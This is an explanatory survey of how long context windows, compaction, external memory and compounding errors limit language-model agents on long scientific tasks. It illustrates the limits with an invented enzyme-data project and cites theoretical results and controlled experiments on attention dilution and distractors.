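# Long context and persistent memory in language-model agents: the limits on long scientific tasks

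## How an agent reads, remembers and works through a scientific task

A language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes by continuing the text it is given. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop: the model chooses an action, such as running code or searching a database, receives the result, and chooses again. Agents now carry out scientific work that takes hundreds of such steps, and they have to keep track of data, decisions and failed attempts throughout. Developers can help by lengthening the input that the model reads at once (long context) or by giving the agent somewhere to keep information outside that input (persistent memory).

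An invented example shows what an agent has to keep track of. A laboratory has measured how fast an enzyme works at different temperatures. It gives an agent 48 files, one for each run of the instrument, and asks above what temperature the enzyme begins to fail. The agent first cleans the data, throwing out six runs that show the enzyme working fast above 60 degrees, which looks impossible. It then fits three models to the rest: a straight line, a smooth curve, and a curve with a sudden break. The first two fits succeed and the third fails. While looking for the reason, the agent discovers that the instrument recorded ten of the runs in Fahrenheit. It converts them, reruns the failed analysis and writes its conclusion.

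But the correction also affects earlier work. The six discarded runs were sound. Four other runs had been in the data at the wrong temperature, and the error figures for the first two models were calculated from data that the agent has since changed. A careful scientist would restore the six runs and refit all three models. Whether the agent does so depends on what it can still see at that point and how it interprets that information.

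### Tokens, the context window and attention

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units that can be as short as one character or as long as a word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, a 40-character row of measurements takes about ten tokens, and a file of 100,000 such rows takes about a million.

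The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit for Claude models covers the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, every earlier message, every tool result, and the model's current output, including its reasoning. Recent Claude models also keep the reasoning from earlier steps in the window, whereas older ones dropped it.

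By late 2026 the leading models all had context windows of about one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. The Claude figures below are Anthropic's own. The figures for OpenAI's newest model come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, and match those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for the previous model. The Gemini figures come from AI Toolbox (2026), a software vendor that checked them against Google's documentation.

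| Model | Context window, in tokens | Longest single output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 input | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Argon and Carbon (Google) | 1,048,576, shared by input and output | 65,536 by default |

Context windows grew very fast before they reached their present size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated the growth at thirtyfold a year when Gemini 2.5 Pro was current. But that model had a window of a million tokens, and Google's newest models have hardly more. Cost is one reason. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that took ten million tokens, but held it back because it was expensive to run. A million tokens can hold the text of ten novels, but only about half an hour of work at a computer if the work is recorded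 as screenshots, which Epoch AI calculates at two a second and 250 tokens each.

A model connects pieces of text within the window through *attention*. As it works out what to write next, it gives every token in the window a weight, large for those that bear on the next word and small for the rest, and draws information from them in proportion. When the agent is about to write down the temperature at which the enzyme fails, the line of output with the fitted value should get a large weight and the list of file names almost none. Every token can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out. A million tokens make a trillion pairs. The model can always link the first line of the window to the last, but it does so less reliably as the window fills. Engineers call the resulting decline in accuracy *context rot*. It is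 gradual and starts well before the window is full.

### The agent loop

The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent's continuity comes from its *harness*, the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and decides what stays in the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a *tool call*, a request for the harness to run code, do a search or use another program. The harness carries out the call, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message that requests no further call. The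 full record of the run, including all its reasoning, calls, results and outputs, is its *trajectory*.

In the enzyme project, the first call might list the 48 files, the second might print the top of one file, and the third might make a table of temperatures. The output of each call stays in the history, whether or not the agent needs it again.

### What 300 tool calls add up to

Suppose the project takes 300 tool calls, and each adds 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words) of reasoning, code and results to the history. The final history is 300 × 4,000 = 1.2 million tokens, which is more than any context window in the table can hold. GPT-6.2 Astra, which accepts up to 922,000 input tokens, would run out of room after call 230 of the 300.

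The amount of text that the model has to process is far larger, because the harness sends the history again at every step. Leaving aside the opening instructions, the model rereads 4,000 tokens after the first call, 8,000 after the second, 12,000 after the third, and so on:

4,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 300) = 4,000 × (300 × 301) / 2 = 180.6 million tokens

The total number of tokens the model processes grows with the square of the number of calls. Doubling the project to 600 calls would double the history to 2.4 million tokens and quadruple the tokens processed to 721 million.

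Nearly all of this is repetition, and *caching* avoids most of the repeated computation. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the provider can store the computation for the old part and process only the 4,000 tokens at the end. Bolin writes that with a cache, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly instead of quadratically. In the example, the model would process 1.2 million tokens afresh and take the other 179.4 million from the cache.

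Caching makes long sessions much cheaper. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a million input tokens cost $8 fresh and $0.40 from the cache. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, called the cached price great news for long agent sessions. Storing new tokens in the cache costs $10 per million, according to TrustList, and prompts of more than 272,000 tokens cost double. At those rates, the input for the 230 calls that fit in the window would cost around $1,600 without a cache and around $100 with one.

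But caching does not free any space in the context window. Anthropic's documentation warns that cached tokens count towards the window like any others, and the model still works from the same long history, with whatever difficulty that brings. The saving is also easy to lose, since it depends on the beginning of the prompt staying exactly the same. In Codex, changing the tools or model mid-run can force the provider to compute everything again, and one early bug had this effect by listing the same tools in a different order. Caches also expire. OpenAI keeps them for 30 minutes or, at a higher price, 12 hours; the options in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* are five minutes and one hour. If one of the enzyme fits takes forty minutes to run, the provider may charge full price for the entire history on the next request.

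### Compaction

When a run's history gets too long, the harness has to drop some of it, usually by *compaction*, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness has the model summarise its own history, with instructions to keep design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Codex compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. Its current version puts part of the result into an encrypted item, so users cannot read that part to check what was kept.

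A harness may also compact long before it has to. Claude Sonnet 5 has a window of a million tokens, but in Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, it compacts at 500,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

Suppose the harness in the enzyme project compacts the history to 10,000 tokens after calls 100 and 200. The history then never grows much beyond 400,000 tokens, and the model processes about 63 million tokens in all, roughly a third of the earlier total. But each compaction removes about 39 of every 40 tokens. Anthropic's engineers warn that a detail that looks dispensable at the time may turn out to matter later. The summary after call 100 will probably mention that the agent removed six runs as outliers. If it leaves out that their temperatures looked impossibly high, the agent will have little reason to reconsider those runs when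 it finds the Fahrenheit error at call 170. Controlled tests of agents give some idea of how often such losses do harm.

Some ways to save space are less drastic. The harness can clear old tool results while keeping a record that the call took place, which Anthropic recommends for results that the agent can fetch again. This is safe enough for the contents of a file on disk, but less safe for a number that a script printed to the screen and never saved. An agent can also hand part of the job to a second agent with its own empty context window. The second agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and send back only one or two thousand, but this is again a summary and can leave out something important for the same reasons.

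### Three places for information

All the information discussed so far has been in the *context*, the text currently in the window. The model can use this text directly, but loses it when the harness removes it or the run ends.

*External memory* consists of notes, files or databases outside the model that an agent writes to and later reads from. It can be as simple as a text file listing what the agent has done and what remains. When Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon, it kept notes over thousands of steps, including maps, running tallies and tactics that had worked. After each context reset, it read the notes and continued from where it had stopped. Codex gained an experimental version of external memory with GPT-6 Astra. The agent keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for old requirements, test results and tool outputs, according to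 InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026). External memory can be almost any size and outlasts the run. But a note about the six discarded runs helps only if the agent wrote it, thinks to look for it, finds it and reads it back into the context, where it takes up tokens.

*Learned memory* is information from experience stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in an internal state that the model updates as it reads. The weights of most models in use stay fixed during a run, so an agent that discovers that a laboratory's instrument mixes its units won't know this in the next project unless it reads a note about it or a person tells it. Learned memory can hold knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a sense of which odd readings are worth a second look, and it takes up no room in the context window. But nobody can open it and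 correct a line, as they can in a file of notes.

Epoch AI suggests that a large enough context might serve much the same purpose, since models can learn from examples in their context window. It estimates that ten billion tokens would hold eight months of recorded computer work. A window that long would be ten thousand times the size of today's, and it would help only if the model could use that much text well.

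### Four different abilities

Suppose the error figure for the straight-line model appeared at call 90, and the agent is now at call 290, comparing its three models. The figure must still be available, either in the context window or in a file. The agent then has to find it among hundreds of results, including several similar error figures. Finding it within the context window is called *in-context retrieval*. To compare the models, the agent also has to combine figures, settings and exclusions from many places into one answer, which is called *aggregation*. Finally, the agent has to know whether the figure still applies. It can remember the number perfectly and still go wrong, because the number describes the data before they were converted from Fahrenheit. *Use validity* refers to whether a correctly remembered result can support the decision now being made.

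These are four different abilities, and an agent can have one without the next. A larger window provides only the first. Good notes provide it too and can make finding information easier, but a correct note becomes outdated if the data change and the agent doesn't update it. A high score on a test of finding facts in a long text is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would notice that its comparison of the three models is out of date.

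Several kinds of evidence bear on these abilities, and they support different conclusions. A theorem can show that a certain type of model must fail beyond some length, but under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Controlled experiments can trace a failure to its cause, though often on artificial tasks and with models a generation or more behind those of December 2026. Benchmarks compare many models on the same work but seldom explain why their results differ. Reports from real research runs come closest to the enzyme project, but so much varies between runs that it is hard to tell why one went better than another.

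## What theory predicts about long inputs and long chains of steps

Three mathematical arguments give reason to expect that even a model that handles short inputs and short runs almost perfectly will have trouble with long ones. The first concerns how attention divides its weight among tokens, the second how much information can pass through a model while it writes a single token, and the third how small error rates add up over hundreds of steps. Each argument rests on simplifying assumptions, some of which do not hold for real agents.

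### How attention thins out

Attention scores each token by how well it matches the information needed, then uses a function called *softmax* to turn the scores into weights. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights always add up to one and no token's weight is exactly zero.

Suppose that one token in a window of n is relevant, and that it scores Δ points more than the other n − 1, which all score the same. Its weight is then

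e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

If a token's attention score is higher than that of each of the other n − 1 tokens by Δ, the token gets half the attention weight when e^Δ = n − 1, or Δ = ln(n − 1). This lead is about 6.9 points at a thousand tokens and 13.8 at a million, so it only has to double while the input grows a thousandfold. If the lead stays at 6.9, the token's weight falls from 50% at a thousand tokens to 9% at ten thousand, 1% at a hundred thousand and 0.1% at a million.

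Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that one token's lead in attention score over the others can't keep growing as the input gets longer. In every layer of a model with a finite vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention over the whole input, attention scores are bounded, so every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the input.

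The theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of code to two small Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each *attention head*, one of the many units in a layer that compute attention separately. The average gap was 5.7 points in one model and 5.8 in the other. With a gap of 5.8, no token in a text that long can get more than about 8% of a head's weight. But the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, enough in principle for a head to pick out one token in a million. So some heads may still work at the lengths of today's context windows, even though all of them must fail at some length.

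The assumption that all the other tokens score the same is also unrealistic. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if m other tokens score within Δ points of the relevant one, the relevant token's weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^−Δ). Twenty tokens within one point limit that weight to about 12%, however short the rest of the text is. In the enzyme project, twenty error figures from similar fits could do more harm than thousands of lines of file names.

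### What heads, layers and other forms of attention change

A real model has many heads in each of dozens of layers, so it can find a fact in stages. An early layer might pick out the most important token in each block of a thousand, and a later layer might then choose among a thousand blocks. Each choice would need a lead of 6.9 points instead of 13.8, although if each kept only half the weight, a quarter of the signal would get through. But earlier tokens can't draw on later ones, so if the question comes at the end, the model has to condense each block without using the question. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that depth also dilutes the contribution of early layers, because every layer adds its output to the running total that later layers read.

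Dilution has been observed in a trained model. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to name the one document in its window that answers a question. It was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents (around a million tokens). In one late layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the output fell by only about a third, so nearly all of what the layer passed on came from the wrong documents. The layer's attention heads also came to rank different documents first. At 5,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%.

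Part of the decline occurred because a larger collection contains more documents that look relevant. A conventional search system built from the same small model fell from 95.5% to 20.2% for this reason. Dilution contributed to the other 20 points of the decline, and two remedies recovered most of them. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents brought accuracy to around 17%. Having the model shortlist 256 documents halfway through its layers brought it to 18.8%. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger commercial model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test without special training. That is close to the search system's result, so much of its decline may also reflect the harder task.

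The right amount of rescaling is hard to determine. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that the scores should grow with log n. If they grow more slowly, all the tokens become alike, and if they grow faster, each token attends only to itself. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) drops the assumption that competing tokens all score equally, and shows that the right amount depends on how many tokens score close to the top. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older open model, did best on texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens with a factor of about (log n)² or slightly more. A small model that learned its own factor on short texts settled near the square root of log n.

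Sparse attention gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero, so extra irrelevant text need not take any weight from the relevant token. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025), a small model with sparse attention was trained on sequences of 64 tokens and recalled 95.3% of items correctly in an artificial task at 65,000 tokens. But a token with zero weight contributes nothing even if it turns out to matter, and the answer to a question about the whole input may depend on thousands of tokens at once.

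Longer reasoning is another possible remedy. Bansal and colleagues prove that, within an attention layer, the attention weight a new token gives a buried fact limits how much of that fact it can take in. More reasoning therefore doesn't help if every step attends to the wrong text, but it can help if one step changes what the model looks for. After a failed fit, for example, an agent might ask which files give temperatures in Fahrenheit, and that question may match the relevant lines much better than the original one did.

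### Positions and training length

Attention scores can depend on tokens' positions as well as their content. Vasylenko and colleagues compare three ways of handling position. The first leaves it out of the scores. The second, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. With a penalty of 0.001 points per token, for example, a measurement 20,000 tokens back loses 20 points, more than the lead it would need to stand out among a million equally scored tokens. The third, the widely used rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens. Distances much longer than those in training produce combinations of angles that the model has not learned to use. Engineers can slow the rotation to bring these angles closer to those seen in training, but this also makes nearby positions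 harder to tell apart.

Unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure that Gollapudi and colleagues measured. They restarted the position count at every document and always placed the question at position 300, so adding documents never produced a new position. The model still broke down at more than about ten times its training length. Lack of training on long inputs may still have contributed, because the model had trained with only 256 documents in its window and had never had to pick one out of thousands. A rival system trained on far longer inputs reached 16.0% with 10,000 documents, against 0.2% for the unmodified small model, but it was about seven times larger.

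Good training material for very long inputs is scarce. Few documents are as long as ten novels, and most words in them are predictable from the few pages before them, so they give a model little practice in connecting a decision on the first page with a number on the last. Records of complete research projects would be better practice, but there are far fewer of them, and developers who generate artificial ones have to make sure that later parts depend on much earlier ones.

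### How much can pass through the model at once

An agent has to combine facts as well as find them. For example, it has to combine the results of all 48 enzyme runs to say whether most of them support a conclusion. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues argue in *Lost in Transmission* (2025) that models struggle with such questions because they can bring only a little information from the earlier text to the place where they write the answer. They formalize this limit with the *bounded attention prefix oracle*, or BAPO.

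Cut the input in two at any point. The BAPO must work out the answer from the second part, plus a limited amount of information about the first:

- a summary of a bits, which it has to make without knowing the second part, and
- up to b individual tokens, which attention can choose after taking the second part into account.

The BAPO otherwise has unlimited computing power, but it must answer correctly wherever the cut falls. A problem is *BAPO-easy* if some fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and *BAPO-hard* if not.

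Looking up the item at a given position is easy because attention needs to fetch only that token, so the summary can be empty. Deciding whether a list of ones and zeros contains more ones is hard. Take a list of eight items and cut it after the fourth. The first half may contain zero, one, two, three or four ones, but a two-bit summary has only four possible values, so at least two of these five counts must share a summary. Suppose two and three share one, and the second half contains two ones. The total is then either four out of eight, which is not a majority, or five, which is. From the summary alone, the BAPO gives the same answer in both cases and gets one of them wrong. Attention to a few tokens could help with a list this short, but for long lists Schnabel and colleagues construct pairs of inputs in which the chosen tokens are also the same.

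A summary that could hold the full count would solve the problem, and even for a million items the count takes only 20 bits. So the argument applies to real models only if they can't reliably pass on even that much. Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without written reasoning. Most did well on easy problems at every length, but on hard ones they did no better than guessing once there were 200 items. Similarly, with hotel reviews, the models could find a single negative review much more reliably than they could say whether most reviews were positive.

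These results support the theory, but they don't show that the limit is built into the transformer, the type of network behind these models. Other theoretical work shows that a transformer can in principle compute a majority, and Schnabel and colleagues don't know why trained models fail to do so. BAPO assumes perfect knowledge of positions, which real models lack, so a problem it classifies as easy may still be hard for them.

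### Why writing things down helps

Written reasoning gets around the limit by breaking a hard problem into easy steps. The model can write a running count as it goes through the list, so at item 501 it needs only the last count and that item. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO with a summary of two bits and access to three tokens can solve any problem a computer can solve, if it can write enough intermediate steps. In their tests, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems, sometimes after writing more than 10,000 tokens.

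Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, proved that the number of reasoning tokens a BAPO with fixed limits needs grows at least in proportion to the size of the input, both for the majority problem and for deciding whether any path connects two points in a network. GPT-5.2's reasoning on these problems grew roughly in proportion to their size, and its accuracy fell sharply when it had too few tokens. At one reasoning token per item, a list of a million items would require a million tokens, nearly eight times the longest output that Claude Fable 5.2 can produce.

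Following a single chain of pointers takes much less reasoning, because the amount depends on the length of the chain and not on the size of the input. An agent might therefore record which file each result came from. In the enzyme project, it could then trace the final temperature back to the raw data in a few steps. If it had to reconstruct those links from the whole history, the work would grow with the length of the history. For counting, the agent can avoid the problem entirely by running a line of code and reading one number.

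### When one error ruins everything

Even an agent that finds and combines information well will sometimes make a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the project. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the agent's 50% horizon:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% per-step accuracy, the horizon is 69 steps, and the enzyme project, with its 300 tool calls, would succeed 5% of the time. At 99.9%, the horizon is 693 steps, and the project would succeed 74% of the time.

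In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this formula that improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. But they also found that accuracy per step fell as runs went on, partly because models tended to repeat errors that were already in their context.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to real results. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and recorded how long each task took people. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, and therefore a half-life. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour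 tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data had allowed the hazard rate to vary, using a curve with an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon:

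| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon would be nearly nine minutes with a constant hazard but only about half a minute with k at 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about twenty times longer. The available data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, which is a serious gap for anyone who needs a reliable agent.

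METR's data compare success on shorter and longer tasks and don't track the error rate within a run, so they don't show that agents become more careful as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within each task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the tasks still running later are mostly easy.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) argues instead that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts because agents rarely detect and undo early errors. But the constant-hazard formula, p^n, already assumes that agents never detect and undo errors. Success would fall faster only if the error rate rose during the run.

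### Errors that come together and errors that get fixed

Errors in real projects are rarely independent. Suppose an agent understands the instrument in half of its projects and gets 99.9% of steps right, while in the other half it misunderstands the instrument and gets 98% right. Its average accuracy is 98.95%, which would give a 4% chance of completing 300 steps without error if errors were independent. The actual chance is 37%, because most of the errors fall in projects that would have failed anyway.

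Errors may also concentrate at certain steps. *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online survey, cites an analysis by Shvets (2025) that found them clustered at important decisions, which made up 5–10% of tokens. This changes the odds of success less. If all the risk in a 300-step project lies in 30 decisions, each with a 10% chance of error, the agent still succeeds only 4% of the time. But it makes sense to check those 30 decisions very carefully, because catching nine in ten of the errors would raise the success rate to 74%.

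Repair can change the shape of the curve altogether. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and a 10% chance at each later step of finding and fixing it. The chance that the work is sound then stops falling and settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, however long the project. If one error in ten can never be repaired, the exponential decline returns, but ten times more slowly:

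| Steps | No repair | All errors repairable | One error in ten permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 91% | 86% |
| 300 | 5% | 91% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 34% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 91% | 5% |

So for very long projects, errors the agent can't undo matter most. Overwriting the only copy of the raw data would be one, and leaving the reason for an exclusion out of a summary could be another.

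Agents repair some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that they recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors (33%) in web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps but sometimes took as many as 48. On the tasks both models attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was about 21 percentage points higher than that of the older Claude 3.7. Outside feedback seems to matter a great deal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning using only their own judgement. In one comparison it describes, the strongest model corrected 17% of its errors while GPT-3.5 corrected 27%, perhaps because the few errors a strong model makes are harder to correct.

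Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agents would have followed again. Claude annotated the runs. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

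### What the formulas leave out

None of these theoretical models can predict how a particular agent will do on the enzyme project. The error formula requires an accuracy per step, but it isn't obvious what counts as a step. The project could be counted as 300 tool calls or a dozen scientific decisions, and the accuracy per tool call can't be used as the accuracy per decision. The attention formula requires the gap between attention scores inside the language model, but developers rarely publish that, or even say what kind of attention their newest models use.

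The problems also affect each other. An agent that struggles to find old results in a crowded window will make more errors and be less likely to notice the evidence that could correct them. Compaction reduces the crowding but may remove that evidence. Code can replace thousands of reasoning steps with one call, but a bug in it can spoil thousands of results at once. Experiments are needed to determine how these effects balance out.

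The error models also leave out steps that are reasonable when taken but become wrong in light of later findings. Discarding the six enzyme runs, for example, was reasonable at the time and became wrong only when the Fahrenheit error was discovered.

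## Controlled experiments on length, distraction and earlier mistakes

As a real project goes on, the agent's history gets longer, more of its results look alike, and mistakes accumulate. If the agent then gets the enzyme's failure temperature wrong, it is hard to tell which of these caused the error. Researchers can test each one separately by keeping the problem the same and changing one thing about the text around it.

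### Adding nothing but length

Do models fail on long inputs only because they can't find the relevant text? To find out, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and split each one into evidence and a question. They put the evidence first, then filler, then the question. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them. The other tasks were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. The filler came in three kinds:

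- essays by the investor Paul Graham
- blank space, which carries almost no information
- masked tokens, which the model could not attend to, so that it read the same text as in the short problem and only the distance between evidence and question changed

In another test, Du and colleagues put the blank space before the evidence, which left the evidence right beside the question. In a separate check, they asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question, to see whether the models could still find both. A copy with a single difference counted as wrong.

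Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had these scores on the sums:

| Test | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | 96% | 37% | 36% | 11% |
| Blank space in between | 96% | 88% | 84% | 48% |
| Masked tokens in between | 97% | 62% | 73% | 47% |
| Blank space before the evidence | 97% | 89% | 91% | 77% |
| Exact copying, with essays | 100% | 92% | 92% | 83% |

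With 7,500 tokens of essays, accuracy fell by 59 points and copying by only 8. So on more than half of the problems, the model could copy out all 50 values correctly but could not add three of them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in the newer Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B retrieved a fact without error from inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

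The table only partly supports the claim that length alone does the harm. At 7,500 tokens, blank space lowered the score by 8 points and essays lowered it by 59, so most of the early damage came from the filler's content. But at 30,000 tokens even blank space halved the score. Masked tokens take no attention weight, so the predicted dilution of attention can't explain the losses they caused. The more likely cause is an unfamiliar distance between evidence and question, and Du and colleagues also suspect a bias from training. Moving the evidence next to the question removes that distance, but the blank tokens continue to take attention weight. Accuracy still fell by 20 points in that test, so length may do harm through both distance and dilution. Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers ran each experiment only once. The score with masked tokens even rose between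 7,500 and 15,000 tokens.

The gap between copying and solving also did not appear in every test. On the maths problems, adding 7,500 tokens of essays lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 points and its copying score by 7, so a failure to find the evidence could account for the whole loss of accuracy.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell far less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, it still got every sum right, and it lost 7 points on the maths problems, 3 on programming and 1 on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in maths. Du and colleagues didn't test copying on these commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite a long input. By late 2026, all the models in the study were several generations old.

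Newer models seem to tolerate much more padding. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded sets of puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles, increasing their length from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, differences small enough to be chance. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks described in a long text, GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44% as inputs grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini-3.8-Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, which was also not statistically significant but could well be a real decline. Neither comparison included a short input, so both would miss any decline over the first hundred thousand tokens.

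Useful text can also reduce accuracy if there is enough of it. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) gave models a worked example that paraphrased the test problem and used the same solution method, then repeated such examples to lengthen the prompt. Accuracy eventually fell below its level without the extra examples.

### Recite, then solve

If a model can copy evidence from a long input but not use it, it should do better after copying the evidence into a fresh, short prompt. Du and colleagues tried this by having the model first recite the relevant text from the long input and then solve the problem from the recited text alone.

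The gain was large for Mistral 7B, a weak model, whose accuracy on the maths problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7% with 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays in the input. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark of long inputs, and on one of them it gained nothing at 128,000 tokens. It also gained about 2 points on inputs of only 4,000 tokens, so part of the benefit may come from picking out the evidence first, regardless of input length.

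The method depends on accurate recitation. On RULER, where the evidence was harder to find, failed retrieval made the open models do worse than when they answered directly. An agent on the enzyme project would also need to know which passages bear on its question. It might recite the three model fits but leave out the note about the six discarded runs.

### Filler that looks relevant

The essays did more damage than blank space, and text that resembles the evidence can do more still. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors, passages that a model can easily take for relevant ones, while holding the length of the input fixed. Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, answered factual questions with this accuracy when the rest of the filler was easy to dismiss:

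| Share of hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 62.0% |

Making the input 32 times longer lowered performance by only 2 points when there were no hard distractors, but by more than 20 when all the filler was hard distractors. At 128,000 tokens, a 10% share of hard distractors caused more than half of the total loss. That is about 13,000 tokens of misleading text, and the model did nearly as badly with 16,000 tokens of it and no other filler. The amount of misleading text seems to matter more than the length of the input, as one would expect if the relevant tokens lose attention mainly to tokens with similar scores.

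Accuracy also depends on where the problem appears in the input. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school maths problems placed either at the end of an input or in the middle, with 50 problems per condition. The filler around them was other maths problems with solutions, other problems without solutions, or news and encyclopedia text. When the problem was at the end, all nine models did well even at 64,000 tokens. When it was in the middle, among solved problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8%. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, and three other recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) changed by no more than 4 points.

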